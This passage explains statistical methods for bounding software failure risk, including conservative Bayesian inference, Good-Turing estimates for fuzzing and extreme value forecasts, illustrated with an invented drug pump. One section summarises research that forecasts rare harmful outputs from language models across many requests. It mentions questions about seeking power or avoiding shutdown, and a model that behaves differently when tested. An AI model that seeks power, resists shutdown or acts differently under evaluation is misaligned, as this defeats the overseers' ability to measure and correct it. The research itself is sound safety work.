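The bound falls by a factor of nine, although nobody has strengthened the main claim. An assessor with no basis for choosing qH can set it to 1. In the original example, this makes the bound 1%, which is the doubt about the claim.

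These figures are upper bounds, so a regulator who treated them as estimates would usually be too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues remark that when carefully demonstrated claims are wrong, they usually don't seem to be very dangerously wrong. At 10⁻⁵ accidents per flight, a fleet making a million flights would have about ten accidents a year. An established airliner's record would soon rule out such a rate, but a new type has no record when it enters service.

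### How success changes the worst case

As demands pass without failure, the assessor can lower the bound safely using conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Ordinary Bayesian updating requires a probability for every possible pfd, which few assessors could justify. The conservative method lets them state only what they can justify. Of all the starting beliefs that fit those statements, it uses the one that gives the worst answer after updating on the evidence.

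Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁵, but doesn't say how high it could be otherwise. If the 10⁻⁵ bound is wrong, the pfd could be 1, so the chance of failure on the first demand could be as high as about 20%.

One success rules out a pfd of 1. A thousand successes all but rule out a pfd of 0.1, since a system that bad would pass them all less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. If the assessor kept 0.1 as the worst case, the 20% doubt would vanish from the calculation and the bound would drop to 10⁻⁵. That bound would be far too favourable, because the pfd might be 0.001, and such a system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 demands.

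The assessor therefore has to look for the worst case again after each success. If the pfd is *q* when the claim is false, the risk after *n* successes is

[pL × qL × (1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ] / [pL × (1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The top line is the probability of *n* successes followed by a failure, and the bottom line is the probability of *n* successes. A high *q* contributes little because the record makes it unbelievable. A very low *q* contributes little because such a system rarely fails. The most damaging value lies in between, at first close to 1/*n*. Working this through for pL = 80% and qL = 10⁻⁵ gives:

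| Demands without failure | Worst pfd if the claim is false | Bound on the risk of the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 125 |
| 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

Bishop and colleagues report that about 1,000 demands without a failure bring the bound down to 10⁻⁴. After that, the bound falls more slowly, because it can approach the claimed 10⁻⁵ but never fall below it.

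Much of the result comes from the 80% starting confidence in the claim. An assessor who initially treated every pfd as equally likely would put the risk after 1,000 successes at 1 in 1,002, about ten times higher. After the same 1,000 failure-free demands, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ with 50% starting confidence and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ with 99%, a difference of a factor of 20.

The thousand demands also carry risk if they take place in service. Before they begin, the assessor can say only that the chance of a failure among them is at most about 21%. This is one reason to release a new system gradually.

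Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, published a general solution in November 2025. It handles any number of statements about the pfd, and it allows for failures during the test. For a system that has passed *k* demands, they relate the worst pfd, *y*, to *R*, the lowest probability of passing the next *m*:

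R = (1 − y)ᵐ × (k + m) / k

With *k* = 1,000 and *m* = 1, this reproduces the worst case of about 1 in 900 in the table.

A second statement can help a great deal at the start. Suppose the assessor is also 95% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻³. After ten demands, this improves the bound from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 500. After 1,000 demands, the second statement makes almost no difference, because the record has already ruled out most of what it excluded.

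### Software that may have no faults

Sometimes an assessor can make the stronger claim that the software may have no faults at all. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and consider it only for software simple enough to make it possible. Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence of good engineering supports this kind of claim better than it supports a claim about failure rate. Reviews and proofs aim to remove or exclude faults, but they do not show whether any remaining faults cause one failure in 1,000 demands or one in 100,000.

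A probability of perfection changes what a clean run can support. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that the software has no faults and assumes nothing about the pfd if it has some. The table compares the lowest probability of continued success with the figure for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started with no opinion:

| Further use without failure | 70% chance of no faults | No opinion |
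|---|---|---|
| As long again | at least 91% | 50% |
| Ten times as long | at least 77% | 9% |
| Forever | at least 70% | 0% |

The probability of perfection in the last row stays at 70% however long the system has run without failure. A fault may cause failures so rarely that no feasible test would have revealed it, and the assessor has not ruled this out. If the assessor could show that any fault would cause a failure at least once in 10,000 demands on average, then 10,000 successes would raise the probability of perfection from 70% to 86%.

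A starting figure of 70% is too high for most programs. Sundell and colleagues report that some people in the safety-critical field consider one fault per thousand lines of code world class. At that density, if faults occur independently, a program of 100 lines has a 90% chance of containing none, but a program of 10,000 lines has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Some faults never cause a failure in a given environment, so the chance of perfection may be somewhat higher. Even so, the approach suits a small shutdown program, but Salako and Zhao say nobody can expect perfection of self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

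### When all the tests pass for the same reason

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. This is reasonable for a reactor protection system that rarely has to act and resets itself between demands, but doubtful for a self-driving car that makes one mistake after another when driving conditions suddenly change, or for a program whose first failure corrupts its memory.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor put a probability on dependence between tests. The model describes a system by its probability of failure on demand (pfd) and by the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If these are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then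 has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million.

A long run without failure could occur because all the tests were easy or because the oracle misses failures. The pump's surge is an example of both, since neither the rig nor the script can reveal it.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why success can eventually lower confidence. Suppose the pump needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000, and the assessor starts with three possibilities:

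- 75%: the pfd is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent.
- 20%: the pfd is just over 1 in 10,000 and the tests are independent.
- 5%: the pfd is just over 1 in 10,000 and every test gives the same result as the first.

As clean runs accumulate, confidence that the pump meets its target changes as follows:

| Clean runs | Confidence that the pump meets its target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
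| 40,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

At first, the successes are mainly evidence against an inadequate pump with independent tests. Later they are also evidence against a good pump with independent tests, because even a pfd of 1 in 100,000 leaves only a 5% chance of 300,000 runs without failure. If the tests always give identical results, a long clean run is as likely as a short one, so identical results become the best explanation of a record that looks too good for independent tests.

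Half a million clean runs could also mean that the pump is better than anyone had hoped. Adding a pump with a pfd of 1 in 10 million to the list of three would delay the fall in confidence but not prevent it. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls to zero for any smooth spread of starting beliefs about the pfd, as long as the assessor gives positive dependence some probability and takes the worst case. Confidence does not fall to zero if the assessor gives some probability to a pfd of exactly zero. With 70% on perfect software and 5% on identical results, it rises towards 93% but no higher, because no number of successes can distinguish between those two explanations.

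Small doubts about whether tests are independent can have large effects. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance of positive dependence, the bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. Allowing for negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, has almost no effect when there are no failures.

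A few failures can remove the difficulty. A single failure among many successes shows that the tests don't all have to match the first. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although this takes many more tests. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, where a failure means a fatal accident, so their result is no reason to welcome one. A team using a test bench can get a similar benefit by making the pump deliver a known overdose and checking that the script fails the run. Half an hour of this would do more to remove the 5% doubt than another 100,000 clean runs.

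The falling curve is best read as a warning about the testing, not as evidence that running without failure makes a pump less safe. It shows that, beyond a certain point, the assessor learns more from examining the rig and the oracle than from running them again.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

The conservative method requires fewer judgments than ordinary Bayesian updating, but it still requires a value for pL, and the result depends heavily on that value. One candidate is the confidence the assessor already calculated from the safety case. If the pump's 10,000 clean runs contributed to that figure, the assessor must not use them again to update it and can shift the bound only with new evidence.

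Using the case this way also brings its weaknesses into the calculation. The assessor may have treated an unlisted assumption as certain, or guessed the weight given to "everything else". Bishop and colleagues would rather have companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected such data. Engineers did not record how often a property they had "proved" turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, had not agreed on what claims they could justify by following its recommended practices.

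The record of earlier projects is a weak substitute. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, 99% confidence in a development method requires 98 successes in 98 projects. Each success must be a product known to have met its target, and if the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, only a huge amount of operation can show that. Aviation comes closest to providing it, because large fleets fly for decades. Rushby's report that investigators had traced no aircraft accident to a flaw in software development supports a high pL in that industry. A pump manufacturer with 20 earlier models cannot claim the same support without showing that its methods and products are similar, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity.

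Evidence about qH is scarcer. Benjamin and colleagues compared total risk with known risk and mostly found ratios between 3 and 10. If claims were never wrong by more than a factor of ten, qH in the airliner example would be 10⁻⁸ and the bound would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, barely worse than the claim. But these ratios are rough averages, and qH has to cover the worst mistakes. The 1982 estimate of the risk on the Space Shuttle's first flight was between 80 and 800 times too low, according to the model that analysts built after the Columbia accident.

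Since no single pL is easy to defend, an assessor should repeat the calculation over a range of values. If the pump is acceptable at both 50% and 99%, the choice of pL hardly matters. If it is acceptable only at 99%, the decision depends on a judgment that the clean runs did not test.

### Test conditions, oracles and changes to the system

Test results apply to use only if the tests resemble use. Salako and Zhao require each test case to be as likely on the bench as it is in service. The pump's timing error shows how a small mismatch can make the rule of three give too low a bound. The error occurs when the rate is changed in the last second of a dose, which happens in only one bench run in 20,000. If nurses on one ward make such a change once in 2,000 infusions, the pump gives a double dose there just as often, exceeding the bench tests' upper bound of 1 in 3,300. Littlewood and Strigini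 warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another.

A weak oracle has a similar effect. If the script catches only a fraction *d* of failures, the tests limit the rate of visible failures, and the rule of three becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

If the oracle catches only half of all failures (*d* = 0.5), the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. For the surge, *d* is zero, so there is no bound. A team cannot learn *d* from a clean record, because an oracle that misses every failure produces the same record as a pump that never fails.

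The system must also stay the same. If the manufacturer updates the pump's software after 10,000 clean runs, those runs are evidence only about the old version. The model Salako and Zhao use for dependent tests cannot represent updates that add or remove faults. Some changes are plainly harmless, but the team then has to argue that they are, and that argument could be wrong.

Repairs after a failure raise the same problem. A team may want to fix the fault and restart its count of runs from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright's result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix made no difference. This is cautious only if the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without failure.

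To show how much a failure costs, Salako and Muhammad calculate the number of demands needed to support a 99% chance of passing the next 46. They compare an assessor who treats every pfd as equally likely with one who agrees on the probability of only three ranges, below 10⁻⁶, from there to 10⁻⁴, and above, and takes the worst case within them:

| Failures during the test | Demands needed, every pfd equally likely | Demands needed, worst case |
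|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

If there are no failures, the cautious assessor needs ten times as many demands, and if there are nine, still more than five times as many. This calculation uses only the number of failures. To estimate how much remains undetected, Sundell and colleagues also use the number of distinct faults that caused the failures.

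If the assessor has stated only one belief, such as being 80% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. In the worst case, the whole 80% lies on a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Only the other 20% remains, and since the assessor said nothing about it, the pfd there may be close to 1. No engineer would believe this of a system that had passed 100,000 demands and failed once. Salako and Muhammad reply that the result is only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs allow. To avoid a guarantee of zero, the assessor has to justify, before the test begins, some probability that the pfd lies in a range that excludes both perfection and frequent failure, such as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

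## Can the defects found so far predict those not yet found?

Suppose two prototypes of the invented drug pump each fail 10 times in 10,000 runs. Engineers trace the first prototype's failures to a single fault and the second's to 10 faults that each caused one failure. A bound that uses only the number of failures is the same for both, but most engineers would expect more new faults from the second. A simple method can estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new fault.

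### The Good-Turing estimate

An ecologist walks through a wood and records the species of each of the first 200 birds she sees. Her list contains 30 species, 6 of which appear only once. She wants to know the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not on her list.

She can estimate this from the birds already on the list. She crosses out one bird and checks whether its species appears among the other 199. If it doesn't, that bird would have been a new species to someone who had seen only the others. She then restores it and does the same for every other bird. A bird counts as new only if its species appears once on the full list. This is true of 6 of the 200 birds, so her estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

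In general, if *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in *n* observations, then

chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ f₁ / n

I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. The algebra confirms it. If species *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all birds, the chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* observations is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all species and dividing by *n* gives

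average value of f₁ / n = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the chance that a bird belongs to species *i* and that none of the *n* − 1 birds before it did. On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a list one bird shorter and very slightly too high for the full list. The ecologist doesn't need to guess how many species live in the wood or how common each is, but each bird must be an independent draw from the same population.

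The 3% is the share of birds that belong to unseen species, and there could be a dozen of those species or several hundred.

Faults here take the place of species. The first prototype has no fault that appeared only once, so the estimated chance that its next run reveals a new fault is zero. The second has ten such faults, so its estimated chance is about 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000.

### From bugs to code

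Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. Testing the pump with 10,000 random infusion programs is a simple example. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* applies the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing to estimate what testers call residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a bug not yet found.

The estimate depends on the number of bugs found exactly once, so it is zero for a campaign that has found no bugs, even after only five inputs. Testers therefore record which elements of the program's code each input reaches, since these are more plentiful than bugs. An element might be a basic block, a stretch of instructions that always runs from start to finish. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to use these records to estimate the residual risk of a campaign that has found no vulnerabilities.

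The reasoning depends on a chain of inequalities, which Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out as follows:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reaches anything new. The coverage rate is the average number of new elements that the next input will reach. It is at least as large as the discovery probability because one input can reach many new elements.

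The first inequality may not hold. The pump's timing error occurs when a nurse changes the rate during the last second of a dose. The code that changes the rate and the code that ends a dose have both run thousands of times, so a run that triggers the error reaches no new code. If the 10,000 runs have reached every code element at least twice, the estimated discovery probability is zero, but the next run still has a 1 in 20,000 chance of giving a double dose.

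Lee and Böhme make the inequality true by definition by counting bugs, as well as code elements, among the things an input can reach. They then estimate the discovery probability from code elements alone, because the campaign has found no bugs. This estimate is accurate only as an average over all possible campaigns. About 30% of campaigns of 10,000 runs would have hit the timing error exactly once, and their estimates would have been too high. A team that has found no bugs did not run one of those campaigns, so the timing error adds nothing to its estimate.

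If a fuzzer generates its inputs independently and has run 10,000 of them without a failure, then by the rule of three, a bug that causes more than 3 failures in 10,000 runs would probably have caused one already, whichever code it is in, provided the oracle can detect it. This bound doesn't depend on coverage, and coverage can't improve on it much. Lee and Böhme count at least one element to avoid estimates of zero, so the lowest coverage estimate from 10,000 inputs is 1 in 10,000, compared with the bound of 3 in 10,000. The coverage estimate is more useful for showing whether the campaign is still reaching new parts of the program.

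### Code elements that arrive together

Suppose that after the pump's 10,000 runs, 20 code elements have each been reached exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

20 / 10,000 = 0.002 new elements per input

Now suppose that all 20 came from only 4 inputs. One of them set the pump to an unusual drug concentration, for example, and the software went through six blocks of code that no other run had needed. If the team leaves out one input at a time, only those 4 inputs turn out to have reached something that the others had not. The chance that the next input reaches anything new is therefore closer to

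4 / 10,000 = 0.0004

The first figure is the coverage rate and the second is the discovery probability. They differ by a factor of five because code elements depend on one another. A program can't reach the code inside a function without first calling it, so it tends to reach new elements in groups.

Lee and Böhme, who presented their work at a software engineering conference in April 2026, use the second calculation:

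discovery probability ≈ inputs that reached at least one element no other input reached / all inputs

They adapted it from a method Ma and Chao developed in 1993 for Chinese poems, where one line can contain many characters that appear only once.

They use an imaginary program to show how badly the older Good-Turing estimate can fail. Most inputs take a path of 20 to 30 elements, but a rare branch leads to paths of about 1,000. After 99 runs, 4 elements have been reached exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters the rare branch, which raises the number of elements reached once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. The number of inputs that reached an element no other input reached rises only from 2 to 3, so the new estimate goes from 0.02 to 0.03.

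For this calculation, Lee and Böhme store only the elements that exactly one input has reached, grouped by input. The obvious method, storing which elements every input reached, would require more than six trillion entries for a day of fuzzing one medium-sized program. When a new input reaches a stored element, the software deletes that element from its group. Any elements that no earlier input had reached form a new group. The estimate uses the number of groups that still contain an element. Lee and Böhme also proved that the software can ignore some elements without changing the result, which removed 36% to 46% of the elements in their test programs.

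#### How accurate is it?

Lee and Böhme tested both estimates on eight widely used programs with between 1,800 and 94,000 basic blocks. The fuzzer ran on each program for 24 hours, and they repeated this 20 times. To find the true discovery probability at any moment, they let the fuzzer generate as many inputs again and counted how many reached code that was new at that moment. Single runs on two of the programs, the font library FreeType and the image library libpng, gave these counts:

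| Program and time | Elements reached once | Inputs that reached them | Later inputs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| FreeType, 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| libpng, 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| libpng, 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For FreeType, the new count is almost exactly right, and the old one is more than seven times too high after a day. For libpng, both counts are too high, and they are the same because the elements did not arrive in groups.

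Across the eight programs, the median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of the old one's. The old estimate's error was typically larger than the true value on seven programs, and the new estimate's on three. Both estimates did worst on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, where the fuzzer found so little new code that there was hardly any data to estimate from.

The difference matters when a tester is deciding whether to stop. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the old one after almost 6 hours. The old estimate's error was on the safe side, though, and the new one has less margin. On one program, libxml2, a tester using the new estimate would have stopped after 57 minutes on average instead of 59. Two minutes hardly matter here, but a team that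 stops the first time a fluctuating estimate dips below its limit will tend to stop too early. It is safer to wait until the estimate has stayed below the limit for some time.

Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the chance of finding an actual bug, using four programs in which a day of fuzzing had found between four and six distinct crashes on average. The new estimate overestimated the true residual risk by a factor of 38 to 348, and the old one by a factor of 124 to 3,557. The improvement on these programs was therefore a factor of 3 to 20, less than the one to two orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract. Most new code contains no bug, so large overestimates are unsurprising.

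The upper bound held in this experiment, but the test was easy. Lee and Böhme chose programs whose bugs the fuzzer could find within a day, and they calculated the true risk from the bugs it found. A bug that the fuzzer never triggered, or that did not crash the program, could not count against the bound.

### When the fuzzer learns

The ecologist's estimate would be wrong if she changed her route whenever she saw a new bird. Most modern fuzzers do something similar. A blackbox fuzzer makes inputs by altering a fixed set of examples, called seeds, without using feedback from earlier runs. A greybox fuzzer records which code each input reaches and adds any input that reaches new code to the seeds. This finds bugs faster, but the later inputs come from a different population than the earlier ones.

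As a result, the chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the campaign. Statisticians call the resulting error adaptive bias. Suppose a fuzzer testing the pump mostly produces ordinary infusion programs in its first 9,900 inputs, and 10 of those inputs reach code that no other input reaches. It then reaches the pump's calibration mode and spends the next 100 inputs on variations of the input that got it there. Another 10 of these reach code that no other input reaches. The estimate for the whole campaign is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. But if the fuzzer keeps varying the calibration input, the chance that the next input reaches something new is closer to 10/100, or 10%.

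*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially and systematically underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls below the allowed risk might be stopping orders of magnitude too early. Underestimating the risk is therefore worse than overestimating it, as happens in blackbox fuzzing, because an overestimate only wastes time.

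In *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, Liyanage (2021) reports a proof that, under realistic assumptions, the bias shrinks as the fuzzer generates more inputs. He also found that the discovery probability fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of inputs, with both on logarithmic scales. A line fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs accounted for more than 97% of the variation on most programs. If this pattern holds generally, a short campaign could predict the results of a much longer one. But even with a close fit on a logarithmic scale, the error can be several times the true value, so an assessor would want to see the errors as well.

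Böhme and his colleagues introduced two kinds of estimator that try to correct for the bias. Reset counts only the elements reached once since the fuzzer last added a seed. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how likely the fuzzer is to pick that seed next. They concluded that engineers could use these estimators to decide with confidence when to stop.

Lee and Böhme's later experiments support this for only one of the two. On the same eight programs, now with a greybox fuzzer, Reset was too low by a factor of at least 100 every time, and typically about 2,600. This is probably partly because it divides a count from the most recent part of the campaign by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. Mean Local was typically about 70 times too high, and a version that groups dependent elements was about 33 times too high. Overestimates are at least safer than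 underestimates, but an estimate that is 33 times too high may never fall far enough to be useful in a safety case.

The same bias affects estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that researchers have struggled to test proposed remedies because they rarely know how much code the fuzzer can actually reach.

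### Extrapolating from the most extreme results

Good-Turing counts record only whether each result is new or familiar. Many tests also measure an amount, which gives more information. Suppose a 5% hourly error would fail the pump's test. If the worst error in 10,000 runs was 1%, a failure seems unlikely. If the ten worst errors were between 4% and 4.9%, the team should expect a failure soon, even though every run has passed.

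Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such cases. Engineers can use it to estimate the highest flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record. They choose a high threshold, keep only the results above it, and fit a curve to how far those results exceed it. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that a result above the threshold exceeds it by more than *t* approaches

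(1 + ξt / σ)^(−1/ξ)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* sets the shape. If *ξ* is negative, there is a limit that no result can exceed. If it is zero, large results become rarer exponentially. If it is positive, they become rarer so slowly that a reliable forecast of the worst case may be impossible.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) applied this to programs that leak secrets through their running time. A careless password check, for example, compares two passwords letter by letter and stops at the first difference, so an attacker who times it can work out how many letters were right. In differential fuzzing, a tool runs the program on two different secrets with the same public input and looks for the largest difference in the number of instructions executed. Baez and colleagues wanted to stop the tool early and forecast the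 largest difference it would have found.

For a password check from a real Java library, they used the first 3,226 results, in which the largest difference was 69 instructions. Only 13 results were above the threshold. They forecast a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 runs, with a 95% interval from 48 to 99. The actual maximum was 96, so the central forecast was about a quarter too low and the interval only just included it. In the forecasts for the next 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs, the actual maximum was above the interval every time.

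The method's average forecast was too low for six of 14 small test programs, by between 3% and 19%. A simpler rule, which takes the largest difference so far as the final answer once enough runs have failed to beat it, was too low for 11 of the 14. In nine tests of larger Java libraries, the method's forecasts were always too high, by between 33% and 207%. In four of those tests, the tool had already found the largest difference before the forecast, so the simpler rule would have been exactly right.

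Overestimating is the safer mistake here, but these results don't show that the method reliably overestimates. Each campaign lasted 30 minutes, so the forecasts covered only what remained of that time. The fuzzer also adapts to earlier results, which violates the theory's assumption of independent draws from one population. Baez and colleagues assume that the process eventually settles down, and they resample the results in blocks to allow for dependence, but they describe this as a practical mitigation rather than a complete fix.

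The method also depends on measuring the right quantity. The pump's surge leaves the hourly total unchanged, so even perfect extrapolation of hourly errors would not predict it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer might test a language model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict failures across more requests than were tested.

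A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may comply with a request it has refused before. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. For a specific reply, they could calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For broader behaviours, they had to sample many replies to the same request and count how many showed the behaviour. Both methods give a probability even for requests the model refused, and the highest probabilities show how close it came to failing.

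The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the highest probability expected in a larger set. Suppose, as an invented example, that the most effective of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most effective of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the most effective of the 1,000 tested.

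They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all requests. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one request succeeds if each is tried once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if every request is nearly harmless. If each of 100,000 independent requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

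For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results for much larger sets. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. As a comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the test results instead of only the most extreme ones. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

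| What they forecast | Typical error, extreme values | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Concentrating on the extremes clearly helps, particularly for the behaviour frequency. Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000. Yet the typical error was a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little practical difference, but a developer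 would not know in advance which forecasts would fail.

The extreme value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Someone who needs an upper bound would therefore have to add a margin, which the method doesn't yet provide. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements they want.

In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key term appeared. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05 overall and 0.14 in the cases that matter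 most, where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad answer. The log-normal curve's errors were 0.12 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

All of these experiments drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, but requests to a deployed model change as attackers learn what works and ordinary users find new uses for it. The forecasts also would not hold for a model that behaved differently when tested. Jones and colleagues think their method could be extended to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. But their experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold, and going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

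### A new tool can find different bugs

An ecologist who walks in a wood only during the day may go for months without seeing a new species of bird. Her Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next sighting is a new species will be close to zero. That estimate will be right for daytime walks, but the wood may still contain owls that come out only at night.

This is the main reason to distrust predictions from past defects. Such an estimate describes what one way of testing is likely to find next, and a different tool may find bugs that the first would never have reached. Lee and Böhme's experiments give an idea of how large the difference can be, although they did not make this comparison themselves. They ran a blackbox fuzzer and a greybox fuzzer on the same programs. The true chance that the next input reached new code, averaged over a day, was:

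| Program | Blackbox fuzzer | Greybox fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 54 |
| SQLite | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10 |
| libpng | 1 in 540,000 | 1 in 150 |
| libpcap | 1 in 36 million | 1 in 51 |

A tester who had used only the blackbox fuzzer on libpcap could have correctly concluded that more of the same testing was almost pointless. But a significant part of the program was still unexplored, as the greybox fuzzer's results show. The table covers new code rather than bugs, but untested code could easily contain bugs.

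People who develop these estimates largely accept that they describe only what the current testing is likely to find. Baez and colleagues state that their model predicts the worst difference the current fuzzing is likely to find, not the worst the program can produce. Lee and Böhme suggest that when the residual risk is low, testers might move on to different seeds or another testing technique. A team can therefore treat a low estimate as a reason to change how it tests, without believing that the program is nearly free of bugs.

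A manufacturer could partly answer the sceptics' objection by leaving out one tool at a time instead of one input. An estimate from a single tool cannot address it. Suppose five different testing tools have together found 40 defects in the pump, 10 of which only one tool found. Leaving out a tool would lose two defects on average, so a sixth tool might find about two more. This is a crude estimate from five observations, and it assumes that the sixth tool differs from the others about as much as they differ from one another. It would not cover defects that every tool misses for the same reason, such as a shared oracle that checks only hourly totals.

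### What a safety case can claim

The pump's team could state its campaign's result in the safety case like this: "After 10,000 programs from this generator, on this software release, we estimate a 4 in 10,000 chance that the next program from the same generator will reach code that no earlier program reached." In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this is a claim about what the team measured, and it needs several sideclaims to become a useful claim about bugs. The generator has to produce the kinds of program that nurses enter, and the oracle has to recognise failures. If the fuzzer learned from earlier results, the estimate has to allow for that. The team also needs separate evidence about bugs, such as the timing error, in code that the tests have already reached.

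The claim should include a range, because an estimate from only four inputs is imprecise. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 10,000. For an extreme value forecast, the team should also report how often earlier forecasts of the same kind were too low. Before relying on the forecast, the team can check this on its own data by using the first half of a campaign to forecast the second half.

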